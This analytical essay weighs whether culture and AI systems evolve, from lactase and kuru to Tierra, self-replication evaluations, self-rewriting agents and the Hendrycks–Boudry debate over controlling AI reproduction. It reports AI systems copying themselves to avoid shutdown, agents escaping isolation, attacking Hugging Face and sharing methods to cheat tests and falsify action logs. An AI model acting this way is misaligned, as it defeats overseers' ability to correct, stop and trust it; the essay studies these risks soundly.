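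There is good reason to think that culture and the brain evolved together, but little evidence that this nearly wiped out our ancestors. Blackmore suggests that related species such as the Neanderthals may have died out because of their own culture, but she calls this speculation, and no one has found evidence for it.

### Milk and lactase

Dairying is the standard example of genes and culture helping each other. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk. Most mammals stop making it after weaning, but about a third of the world's adults still make it, a trait called lactase persistence. Where people kept cattle, goats or sheep, carriers of the genetic variants for this trait could get more from fresh milk. They left more descendants, who had more reason to keep dairy animals.

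But genes were slow to respond. In 2022, Richard Evershed and colleagues compared traces of milk fat in ancient pottery with DNA from ancient skeletons, and found that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before many of them could digest it as adults. The main European variant first appears in the DNA record around 4700 BC and became common only around 1000 BC. In the meantime, people could have made cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose than milk. Evershed and colleagues suggested that famine and disease drove the variant's rise, because diarrhoea that is only unpleasant for a healthy person can kill someone who is starving or ill.

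The practice therefore spread before the gene became common. Something similar is happening now. Waring and Wood list lactase pills and non-dairy foods among the remedies for a modern diet that contains more milk than some people can digest.

### Kuru

A funeral custom spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed more than 2,500 people in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea during the twentieth century, most of them from the Fore people. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold. The Fore ate their dead relatives as an act of mourning, and one infected body could infect many mourners. Women and children usually ate the brain, so they made up most of the victims. At its worst, kuru killed about 2 per cent of the population a year in some communities.

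Richerson and Boyd write that beliefs leading to early death will tend to disappear. Kuru shows how long that can take. The disease often appeared years after a feast, sometimes more than 50, so mourners had time to teach the custom to their children. The delay also hid the cause, and many Fore blamed sorcery.

In 2009, Simon Mead and colleagues reported a variant of the prion protein gene that they had found only in people from the kuru region. None of the kuru patients carried it, but half of the otherwise genetically susceptible women from the worst-affected area did. Families with the variant had also lost fewer members to the disease. Mead's team concluded that kuru had made the variant more common by killing people who lacked it. In 2015, researchers confirmed in mice that the variant protects against kuru.

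So a cultural practice had become dangerous enough to change human genes within a few generations. The epidemic ended because the Australian administration suppressed the feasts in the 1950s, not because of the genetic change. Kuru then faded as the people who had already caught it died. As far as anyone knows, nobody born after about 1960 has had the disease.

### Smaller families

The largest effect of culture on the copying of human genes today is probably the fall in family size. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. In South Korea, the average was 0.72 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, so without immigration, 13 per cent of the original number remain after five generations.

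Biologists have found low fertility hard to explain, because richer people could support more children but often have fewer. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares the main evolutionary explanations. In one, selection never shaped people to want a particular number of children, because sex reliably produced them until modern contraception. In another, parents who live by wages keep investing in each child's skills, because further education pays off at almost every level. Neither explanation implies that low fertility is good for people's genes.

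A third possibility is that small families lead to more descendants in the long run. For example, two well-educated children with good incomes might leave more than five poor ones. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies explored this idea in theory instead of examining what people actually did.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run, using records of Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Over four generations, the descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have more children. People who had more children ended up with more descendants.

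Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, used data on more than 10,000 people from the same group. They describe earlier findings that children with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less as adults, and that the disadvantage continues among their descendants. Parents who want successful children therefore have a good reason to have few, though in the Swedish records this leaves fewer copies of their genes. The evidence comes from one prosperous country over less than a century, and a famine or war might still favour the descendants of richer families.

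Low fertility is the clearest large-scale case of culture working against genes, but it does not obviously harm people, since many parents are glad to have fewer children and better lives. Early farming, by contrast, harmed people but helped their genes spread. Waring and Wood report that the first generations of farmers were less healthy and worse fed than people had been before, yet farming societies spread over most of the world. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* estimates that the world's population grew about 1,200-fold, from about six million just before farming to almost seven billion when the paper was written. Measured by number of copies, culture has so far been very good for human genes.

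### Parents and peers

Blackmore's conjecture that culture became riskier as people learned more from peers and less from parents rests on her comparison with parasites.

Family size fits this idea well, because a custom that reduces fertility can last only if people keep learning it from outside the family. Suppose half of a population follows a custom of small families and has half as many children as everyone else. If all children copied their parents, only a third of the next generation would follow the custom. It would keep its share at half only if a quarter of the children from larger families adopted it from someone else.

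Blackmore's assumption that culture once passed mainly through families is less certain. In 1986, Barry Hewlett and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza reported that the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, had learned about 80 per cent of the skills studied from their parents. But Sterelny, drawing on other ethnographic studies, describes people learning from much of their community. He also describes people often moving between small bands, which would have given children many teachers besides their parents.

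Religion, Blackmore's favourite example of a harmful meme, also fits her conjecture poorly. She thinks religions trick people into spreading them, and she writes that people usually catch them from their parents. This would be a serious problem for her conjecture if she meant that religion reduces the number of children people have, but her main complaint is that false beliefs burden believers throughout their lives. Some strict religious groups, such as the Amish, have very large families, so a belief could do the harm she describes and still spread from parent to child. The theory of virulence predicts how transmission affects survival and reproduction, not whether people are deceived or unhappy.

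People also have some choice about what they learn from their peers, unlike whether they catch measles. Peers spread fraud and dangerous fashions, but also vaccination and warnings about fraud. The end of kuru depended on influence from outside the family, because children who learned only from their parents would have gone on holding the feasts. Blackmore's conjecture is therefore plausible for habits that reduce fertility, but there is little evidence that learning from peers makes culture more harmful overall.

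### Is culture overtaking genes?

Waring and Wood, an economist and an ecologist at the University of Maine, believe that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system of human inheritance. They made the case in their 2021 review and developed it in a 2025 *BioScience* paper. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood said in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*.

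In their preprint of the later paper, Waring and Wood divide the process into three stages. At first, genes limit how much culture people can learn, so genes do hold culture on a leash. Then genes and culture help each other, as in dairying. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can adapt to them, which they call cultural preemption. For example, glasses correct poor eyesight, so people with poor eyesight no longer have fewer children because of it.

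Caesarean section is one of their main examples. It saves mothers and babies who would once have died because the baby's head was too large for the mother's pelvis. The surviving babies inherit the genes involved, which makes the operation slightly more likely to be necessary in the next generation. In 2016, Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues estimated with a mathematical model that this mismatch had risen from about 30 to as many as 36 in 1,000 births since the operation became routine. If Blackmore is right that culture enlarged the brain, caesareans now prevent some of the deaths that culture made more likely.

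Preemption makes people more dependent on the culture that helps them. Waring and Wood predict that medicine will allow more genetic problems to build up, which will increase the need for medicine. This dependence is a more convincing danger than a parasite killing its host. People are better off at every step, but they would be in greater trouble if hospitals stopped working.

Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. One compares how much of the variation in a trait culture explains with how much genes explain. If C is the share that culture explains and G is the share that genes explain, the measure is

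C / (C + G).

If culture explains 30 per cent of the differences between people in some trait and genes explain 50 per cent, the measure is 0.375. Their other measure is the share of variation in people's fitness that comes from differences between groups. Both would approach 1 at the end of the transition. Waring and Wood think that humans have recently entered the third stage but are a long way from finishing it. They acknowledge that genes still have an overwhelming effect on human traits. They have not calculated either measure for the whole species.

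The differences that culture explains are an imperfect measure of its importance. If only some people have clean water, the water supply explains a lot of the variation in people's health. Once everyone has it, the water supply explains none of the variation, although everyone depends on it. The measure could therefore fall as people came to rely more on culture. Waring et al. (2021) predict that the heritability of human traits (the share of variation that genes explain) will decline as cultural variation grows. But if schools and clinics made people's circumstances more alike, heritability would rise instead.

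The theory's more ambitious claim is that culture is turning human groups into new evolutionary individuals. Because institutions such as hospitals and armies belong to groups, Waring and Wood expect people's survival to depend more and more on the groups they live in. They suggest that in the distant future societies might evolve as "superorganisms", somewhat as ant colonies do.

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that humans are becoming parts of a larger individual. People belong to families, trades, clubs and nations whose boundaries cut across each other, so it is hard to identify the unit that selection would act on. Their specialisation is mostly behavioural, and they can usually change jobs, whereas a nerve cell can't become a liver cell. The parts of a new individual also normally become simpler, as the mitochondrion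 did when it lost most of its genes, but McShea sees little sign of that in people.

His most serious objection is that societies rarely reproduce. An empire that absorbs its neighbours grows without producing offspring. Selection builds complex adaptations when there are many varied offspring, so that the better ones can replace the worse. A few large societies that grow or shrink provide much less variation for selection to act on. Nejad Kourki develops this objection and applies it to Waring and Wood by name.

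Waring and Wood have a partial reply. In 2021, they argued that people can belong to several groups at once, and that groups can compete without anyone dying, as long as the groups affect who survives and has children. Nejad Kourki rejects this kind of defence because the theory explains how adaptations accumulate only if the new units reproduce. Even Yohay Carmel, who suggests in *Human societal development* that society is undergoing a transition of its own, doubts that this is the same kind of change as the origin of animals or insect colonies.

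These objections do little to weaken the claim about inheritance, since culture could replace many functions of genes without turning societies into organisms. Waring and Wood compare the change to the move from RNA to DNA. In that case, though, cells could have copied their RNA sequences into DNA and used them there. Databases now hold complete human genomes, but making a person still takes a living cell and a pregnancy.

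## Whether information in machines is copied, varied and selected without people

Blackmore's first premise is that information in machines will evolve without people. To meet her test, machines must copy, vary and select the information themselves. A system can do one of these while people still do the others.

Digital information has already evolved without people copying, altering or choosing it. So far, the only clear cases are inside programs that people wrote to make this happen.

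### Evolution in closed programs

The computer viruses of the 1980s gave researchers the idea of studying evolution in software. Steen Rasmussen added random mutations to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, many of the mutants were too unstable for scientific experiments. A year later, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, which stopped programs from writing over one another's memory.

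Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The system introduced occasional errors, and when its memory filled up, it deleted programs, usually the oldest. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Some of them, only about 45 instructions long, had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that other programs then evolved defences against these parasites, and that "hyper-parasites" also appeared. Ray had not written the parasites, the defences or the hyper-parasites into Tierra. Parasites of the same kind appeared in the Qβ RNA experiments.

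If Blackmore's test is taken literally, a third replicator existed in the early 1990s. It was harmless because its programs could run only on a simulated computer that Ray had designed, and he could switch it off. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that such systems are open only in that people don't impose selection. They stay in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a real computer.

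In Avida, a later system, programs also copy themselves with errors, but experimenters can reward some of them with extra processing time. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for carrying out logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. Nobody wrote the successful programs, but the researchers' choice of rewards strongly affected what evolved.

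Most evolving software is less independent than this. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* notes that neural networks in evolution experiments usually don't copy themselves. A separate algorithm copies them and adds mutations according to rules the modeller chose.

### Who does the copying

Computer worms, which spread from one machine to another over a network, are the best example of software that copies itself outside a sandbox. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. But every copy was the same 376 bytes, so there were no variants to select from.

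In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves, giving each system ten attempts. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times each. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running separately from the original and answered a greeting.

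The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it login details for a second computing environment with its own graphics processor. The system's files already contained the model's weights, its code, and scripts for starting it. The researchers didn't give it the steps, and they left some necessary software off the installation list so that the system had to identify what was missing. "No human intervention" therefore refers to what happened after a person had given the order and provided the materials.

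Pan and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself without being told to. Müller and colleagues cite the study as evidence of self-replication without explicit prompting, but that applies only to this scenario, because in the main test the researchers explicitly prompted the system to copy itself.

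Britain's AI Security Institute has broken self-copying down into skills such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy on a new machine. It tested seven leading models on 20 kinds of task. On 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. No model could do every part of the job.

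In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It adds that models have improved at several of these skills "only in controlled, simplified environments".

Making one copy is easier than keeping a line of copies going. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies could persist and replicate in different computing environments, and found serious obstacles, including models' difficulty in keeping track of earlier information and making decisions with other agents. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told openly available models to break into computers prepared for the test. The models left working copies of themselves there in 0 to 33 per cent of the runs they did not refuse,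 and some copies made further copies.

As with a disease, a population of copies would grow only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody stopped it. That depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If 20 per cent of attempts succeed, each copy needs more than five attempts. The number it gets would depend on how quickly people noticed. These experiments did not measure that, because the researchers set the time limits and wanted to see what the systems could do.

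Some AI agents might be much easier to copy than the models they run on. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents whose instructions, memory and habits fit into text files of about 50 kilobytes. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes, more than half a million times as much. These agents could spread by copying only their text files and using a model that a company already runs. The company could cut off access, but it would first have to tell these agents apart from its other customers. The post describes a possible threat rather than an observed case.

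### Where variation comes from

People retelling a story make many errors, whereas computers make so few that copying alone supplies almost no variation. The bacterium *E. coli* acquires a new mutation about once in a thousand divisions. If one in a million copies of a program contained an uncorrected error, the bacterium would produce variants a thousand times as often as the program. A random change to ordinary software is also likely to break it or do nothing useful.

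Tierra evolved because Ray built errors into it and designed a language in which programs could often survive them. Elsewhere, somebody or something has to edit the information to produce variation, and for worms and viruses this has mostly been people. Boudry mentions viruses that alter their own code to avoid detection. Usually the alteration changes how the virus looks but not what it does. Each new copy gets a new disguise, so a copy that happens to escape detection doesn't pass its disguise on. Selection can't build on this variation because it isn't inherited. When defenders learn to recognise a virus, the next improvement usually comes from a programmer.

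People also supply most of the variation in AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further on new data, or by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The researchers treated the old model as the parent and the new one as its offspring. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own.

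Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels and documentation, which cover details such as the licence, languages and intended task. Models in the same family resembled one another more than models picked at random. However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more alike than a parent and its offspring, which random mutation would not produce. If each label had a 10 per cent chance of changing, a fine-tuned model would match its parent on 90 per cent of labels, but two models from the same parent would both keep the original label in only 81 per cent of cases. Siblings can be more alike than parent and offspring only if developers tend to make the same changes.

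As developers derived new models from existing ones, they tended to adopt more permissive licences, replace support for many languages with English alone, and provide shorter documentation that relied more on templates. Laufer and colleagues suggest that models adapt to pressures from the market and developers' habits.

But a trend of this kind doesn't require selection. Suppose that 30 per cent of the offspring of models with restrictive licences get permissive ones, and that the reverse never happens. After five generations, only 17 per cent of the descendants of a model with a restrictive licence still have one, even if every model has the same number of offspring. This resembles Sperber's attractors, in that developers repeatedly arrive at the same form.

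The data have two further weaknesses. They cover models' labels rather than their weights, and a developer can rewrite a model's description while changing little of what it has learned. They also lack many family links. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found no information about parentage for more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, and proposed inferring it from the weights.

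### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), AI agents produce the variation. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That program would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses testing instead.

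The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems. It discards any agent that doesn't run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive.

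After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, and the score on a second set, Polyglot, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of handling long texts. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes, and when each new agent could descend only from the most recent one.

A new agent inherits its parent's code, including changes that earlier agents made, so this is heritable variation that no person wrote. Agents could improve their tools and working methods, but not the language models they relied on, which companies had already trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents might later rewrite the code that trains these models, but did not attempt this because of the cost.

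People controlled selection by choosing the tests and writing rules that the agents could not change. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has several offspring can therefore be less likely to reproduce than one that scores 30 per cent and has none. The researchers included this penalty for having offspring, which natural selection lacks, because they wanted to explore many designs.

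Boudry uses this to dispute the view of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls reproduction. He is right about who selects in this experiment. But the experiment removes one obstacle to such a scenario, because it shows that software can produce useful variations without relying on accidents or programmers.

Newer systems leave more of the variation and selection to software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes "Hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more control over variation, but it does not by itself give them control over the tasks that determine which agents have descendants.

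### Inheritance through training data

A model can pass on a trait without anyone copying its weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that the student sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data contained no mention of it.

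Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary prose instead of numbers. They used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase other texts, then trained student models on the paraphrases. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. It rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so developers could not have prevented the effect by checking what the text said.

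This is a form of heredity, but the experiments don't show evolution, because the researchers gave the teachers their preferences and decided which students to train. A teacher's preference for an animal didn't increase the number of students trained from it. The trait might also fade. If each student acquired half of its teacher's extra preference, only 3 per cent would remain after five generations.

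A trait that nobody chose could still spread if it came with one that developers wanted. Suppose companies choose the model with the best mathematics scores to write training data, and this model also has a bias nobody has noticed. Models trained on that data may inherit both the skill and the bias, even though people selected only for the skill. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits near a useful one.

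### Messages that outlasted the agents

Information can also pass between AI agents while they run. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a security test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The research organisation METR examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board that the agents set up.

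The techniques on this board came closer to meeting Blackmore's test than anything in the self-copying experiments. Agents posted methods for cheating on the test they were taking, and others tried them, changed them and passed them on. One method for falsifying the record of an agent's actions went through several increasingly sophisticated versions, and about 7 per cent of the agents in METR's data eventually used it. No person copied, altered or chose these methods. But the agents improved them on purpose, so the progress may owe more to engineering than to competition between versions. The episode also lasted only a few days.

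The agents themselves did not reproduce. OpenAI launched them in batches, and an agent whose ideas spread widely didn't leave more agents like itself. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. The messages could spread and remain on the board after their authors had stopped running, but they needed OpenAI to keep supplying agents to read them.

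It would be different if what an agent learned affected both what its successors were like and how many it had. For example, a company might save the notes of its most successful agents and use those notes to start more agents. The agents would have heredity and differences in fitness, though people would still control their reproduction.

### Electricity and hardware

In all these cases, people supply the electricity and the computers, but this doesn't prevent evolution. An influenza virus can't produce its own energy or build its own proteins, yet it evolves quickly in cells that do both. Computer worms have also run on people's computers without the owners' knowledge.

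Because machine replicators depend on people, people could stop one by disconnecting computers or no longer making them. A few factories make advanced chips, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Software that outlasted people would need to run this whole supply chain, and no AI system is known to have done anything similar.

Software could still depend on people after escaping the control of any particular person. An agent that earned or stole money could rent computers from a company that took it for an ordinary customer. The company's staff would keep the machines running without having decided to support a replicator. The AI Security Institute tests whether agents can obtain computing power, but it uses simulated services, so its results don't show how long an agent could keep paying for real ones.

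### Which conditions each case meets

The table shows who or what does each part of the work.

| Case | Copying | Heritable variation | Selection | Electricity and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs | Errors that Ray built in | Competition for memory and processing time | People |
| Avida | Programs | Built-in errors | Competition, with rewards that people set | People |
| Computer worms | The worm | Mostly people | Some, between versions that people write | People, often unknowingly |
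| Models on Hugging Face | People | People | Mostly people | People |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software | AI agents | Software, using tests and rules that people set | People |
| Self-copying tests | AI systems, usually on instruction | None intended | None | People |
| Traits in training data | People, by training students | Passed on by the teacher, imperfectly | None shown | People |
| Techniques on the agents' message board | AI agents | AI agents | AI agents, for a few days | People, who also launched the agents |

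Tierra is the only clear case in which software or the system's built-in rules did all the copying, varying and selecting, and it was a closed world. The message board may be a second case, but it is hard to tell selection from deliberate improvement there. Premise 1 is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has shown that it is true of a lasting population of AI systems outside an experiment.

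The separate parts now exist, and a developer could combine some of them without meaning to create anything that evolves. For instance, an agent that rewrites its own instructions might also be able to start new agents. A test of any single ability can therefore miss the danger.

### Measuring whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for AI systems in use. Their question is "Can this system become a lineage?" They would have assessors look for five properties:

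- The system can copy itself or start new agents.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or other components persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies those components, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, because of test scores, sales, users' attention or success in avoiding removal.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

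One cited example is Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. The agent varies and its changes persist, but it is a single agent, not a population. Assessing whether it is a replicator would also require finding out whether it can produce other agents that inherit the changes.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of their instructions, memories, tools and merged models. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would also have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance. These are sensible precautions, but most are rules rather than measurements. Rana and Singh don't say how much heredity or selection would be too much.

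Breeders have a simple formula that could help fill this gap. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is

R = h² × S,

where S is the difference between the average of the parents, counted by how many offspring each leaves, and the average of the whole population. The factor h² is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. Suppose that agents ask for more access than they need in 10 per cent of tasks, but that the agents from which new ones descend do so in 14 per cent. If the new agents inherit half the difference, the average rises to 12 per cent. If the operator starts every new agent from the same original files, h² is zero and the average stays at 10 per cent, however strongly conditions favour the greedier agents.

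Assessors could use the formula to detect evolution in a trait that nobody meant to select. They would need to know which agent descended from which. Parentage is missing for most models on Hugging Face, which suggests that developers will not record it reliably unless they are required to.

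## Who controls the reproduction of AI systems, and why it matters

Blackmore's fourth premise is that people cannot restrain a new replicator. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and retire, so if machine information began to evolve, they would start out as its breeders. In an abstract reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and no person controls reproduction. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether people can keep a breeder's control and how much safety it provides.

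### Competition among developers

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks breeders have less control than they appear to, because competition limits their choices. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Hendrycks (2024) goes further in lecture slides with the same title, calling some amount of misalignment (a mismatch between what AI systems do and what people want) "inevitable".

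He describes how this could happen in a story he calls speculative. Companies give their agents different tasks and different limits, which creates variation. They copy designs that work well for their rivals, so successful designs spread. Because agents cost less than staff, companies hand over more and more decisions, and after months without a mistake they stop checking. Companies that refuse fall behind. Eventually agents help to build their own successors, and the original designers' intentions have less influence with each generation.

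In Hendrycks's argument, selfishness arises from the limits companies set for their AI agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better, because it can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that helps.

Whether an unscrupulous agent does better than a law-abiding one depends on enforcement. If an offence earns a company £1 million, the fine is £10 million and the authorities catch one offence in 20, the expected fine is £500,000 and the offence is profitable. If they catch one in five, the expected fine rises to £2 million and the company should expect to lose money. An agent that judged these odds perfectly would never do worse than a law-abiding one, but under strict enforcement it would hardly ever do better, and any agent that misjudged them would cost its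 owner money. So competition favours unscrupulous agents only where the law is weak or offences are hard to detect.

The argument also uses the word "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system that puts people out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of human beings, and so is a tractor that replaces farm workers. Premise 4 is about human control, and many selfish systems could spread without any of them resisting it.

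### Selection by people with foresight

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich published *The Selfish Machine?*, the main reply to Hendrycks, in 2025. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but object that the conditions are minimal and that very different processes meet them.

They compare such processes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, or how much their members' success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Textbook cases of evolution lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further away. Most computer viruses are marginal because they don't mutate.

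Boudry and Friederich place AI systems far from the textbook region on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI systems under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, accidental changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, as developers borrow one another's ideas |
| Selection | No one chooses | People choose, with some idea of the consequences |

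However, a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily less dangerous, since borrowing and deliberate design can both speed it up. Only the difference in the last row, how selection is guided, is very reassuring, and Boudry and Friederich also consider it the most important.

AI development has been compared to domestication. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. An animal "goes feral" when it escapes human control and breeds on its own again.

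Domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the broad definition, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness from what happens when selection is blind.

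Hendrycks can reasonably use a broad definition of natural selection that includes artificial selection. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that "artificial selection is just one type of natural selection". But under that definition, natural selection does not generally tend to make animals selfish towards people, as the dogs show, so his second premise fails for systems that people breed. The point about weak enforcement still stands, but it is an argument about incentives and would hold even if AI systems never evolved.

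Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be domesticated as long as people controlled which ones were copied. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. Even if that is right, people could do enormous damage with machines that never copy themselves.

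### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this picture assumes somebody is in charge of reproduction. They consider the situation more like ecology than animal husbandry, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may select for skill in attacking computers.

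Boudry answers that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred their crops through many separate decisions, often unconscious, without a central programme. He adds that breeders who want different things should produce AI systems with different traits, as they have with dogs, which makes it less likely that all systems will become power-seeking.

Developers who breed AI systems for different purposes can still change them in the same way if they also want something in common. One developer may want an agent that writes advertisements and another an agent that books flights, but most customers dislike being interrupted. If both developers keep the versions that ask permission least often, both lines will come to ask less, although neither developer set out to reduce human oversight. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for this kind of process,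 in which farmers who kept their best animals changed the breed without intending to.

Boudry also rejects the idea that harmful products of this kind are selfish replicators. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive because they wanted to make money, and he thinks it adds nothing to say that the cigarettes manipulated smokers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger effect. Boudry's description is more useful here because it identifies the companies that could behave differently.

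Both sides describe the situation in the same way and disagree mainly about what to call it. For premise 4, it matters more whether anyone could reverse a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon. If it has published the weights and 10,000 people have downloaded them, people still control every copy, but no one person can recall them all. "Breeder scenario" covers both cases, so readers can infer little from the label alone about how much restraint is possible.

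### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise a more serious objection to comparing AI systems with domestic animals. Farmers have bred sheep for wool and cattle for milk, traits that don't help an animal escape. But AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers conclude that this will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control.

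Breeders know this problem as a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also changes another. The biologist Russell Lande set out the general mathematics in 1979. Let Δx be the change in intelligence per generation, and Δy the change in how hard the systems are to control. Measure both traits on scales that make their heritable variation equal to 1, and let r be the correlation between them in what the systems inherit. If developers select for intelligence with strength b and against being hard to control with strength c, then

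Δx = b − rc

Δy = rb − c.

If developers ignore control, c is zero and the systems become harder to control by rb in each generation. To keep control steady, developers need c = rb. Putting that into the first equation gives

Δx = b(1 − r²).

Holding control steady reduces progress in intelligence by 4 per cent when r is 0.2 and by 64 per cent when r is 0.8. A company racing its rivals could easily accept the smaller loss but might not accept the larger one. The calculation also assumes that developers can measure how controllable a system is.

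Boudry in effect thinks that r is close to zero. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and although the programs now play far better than any grandmaster, they are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and would arise only if somebody programmed it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

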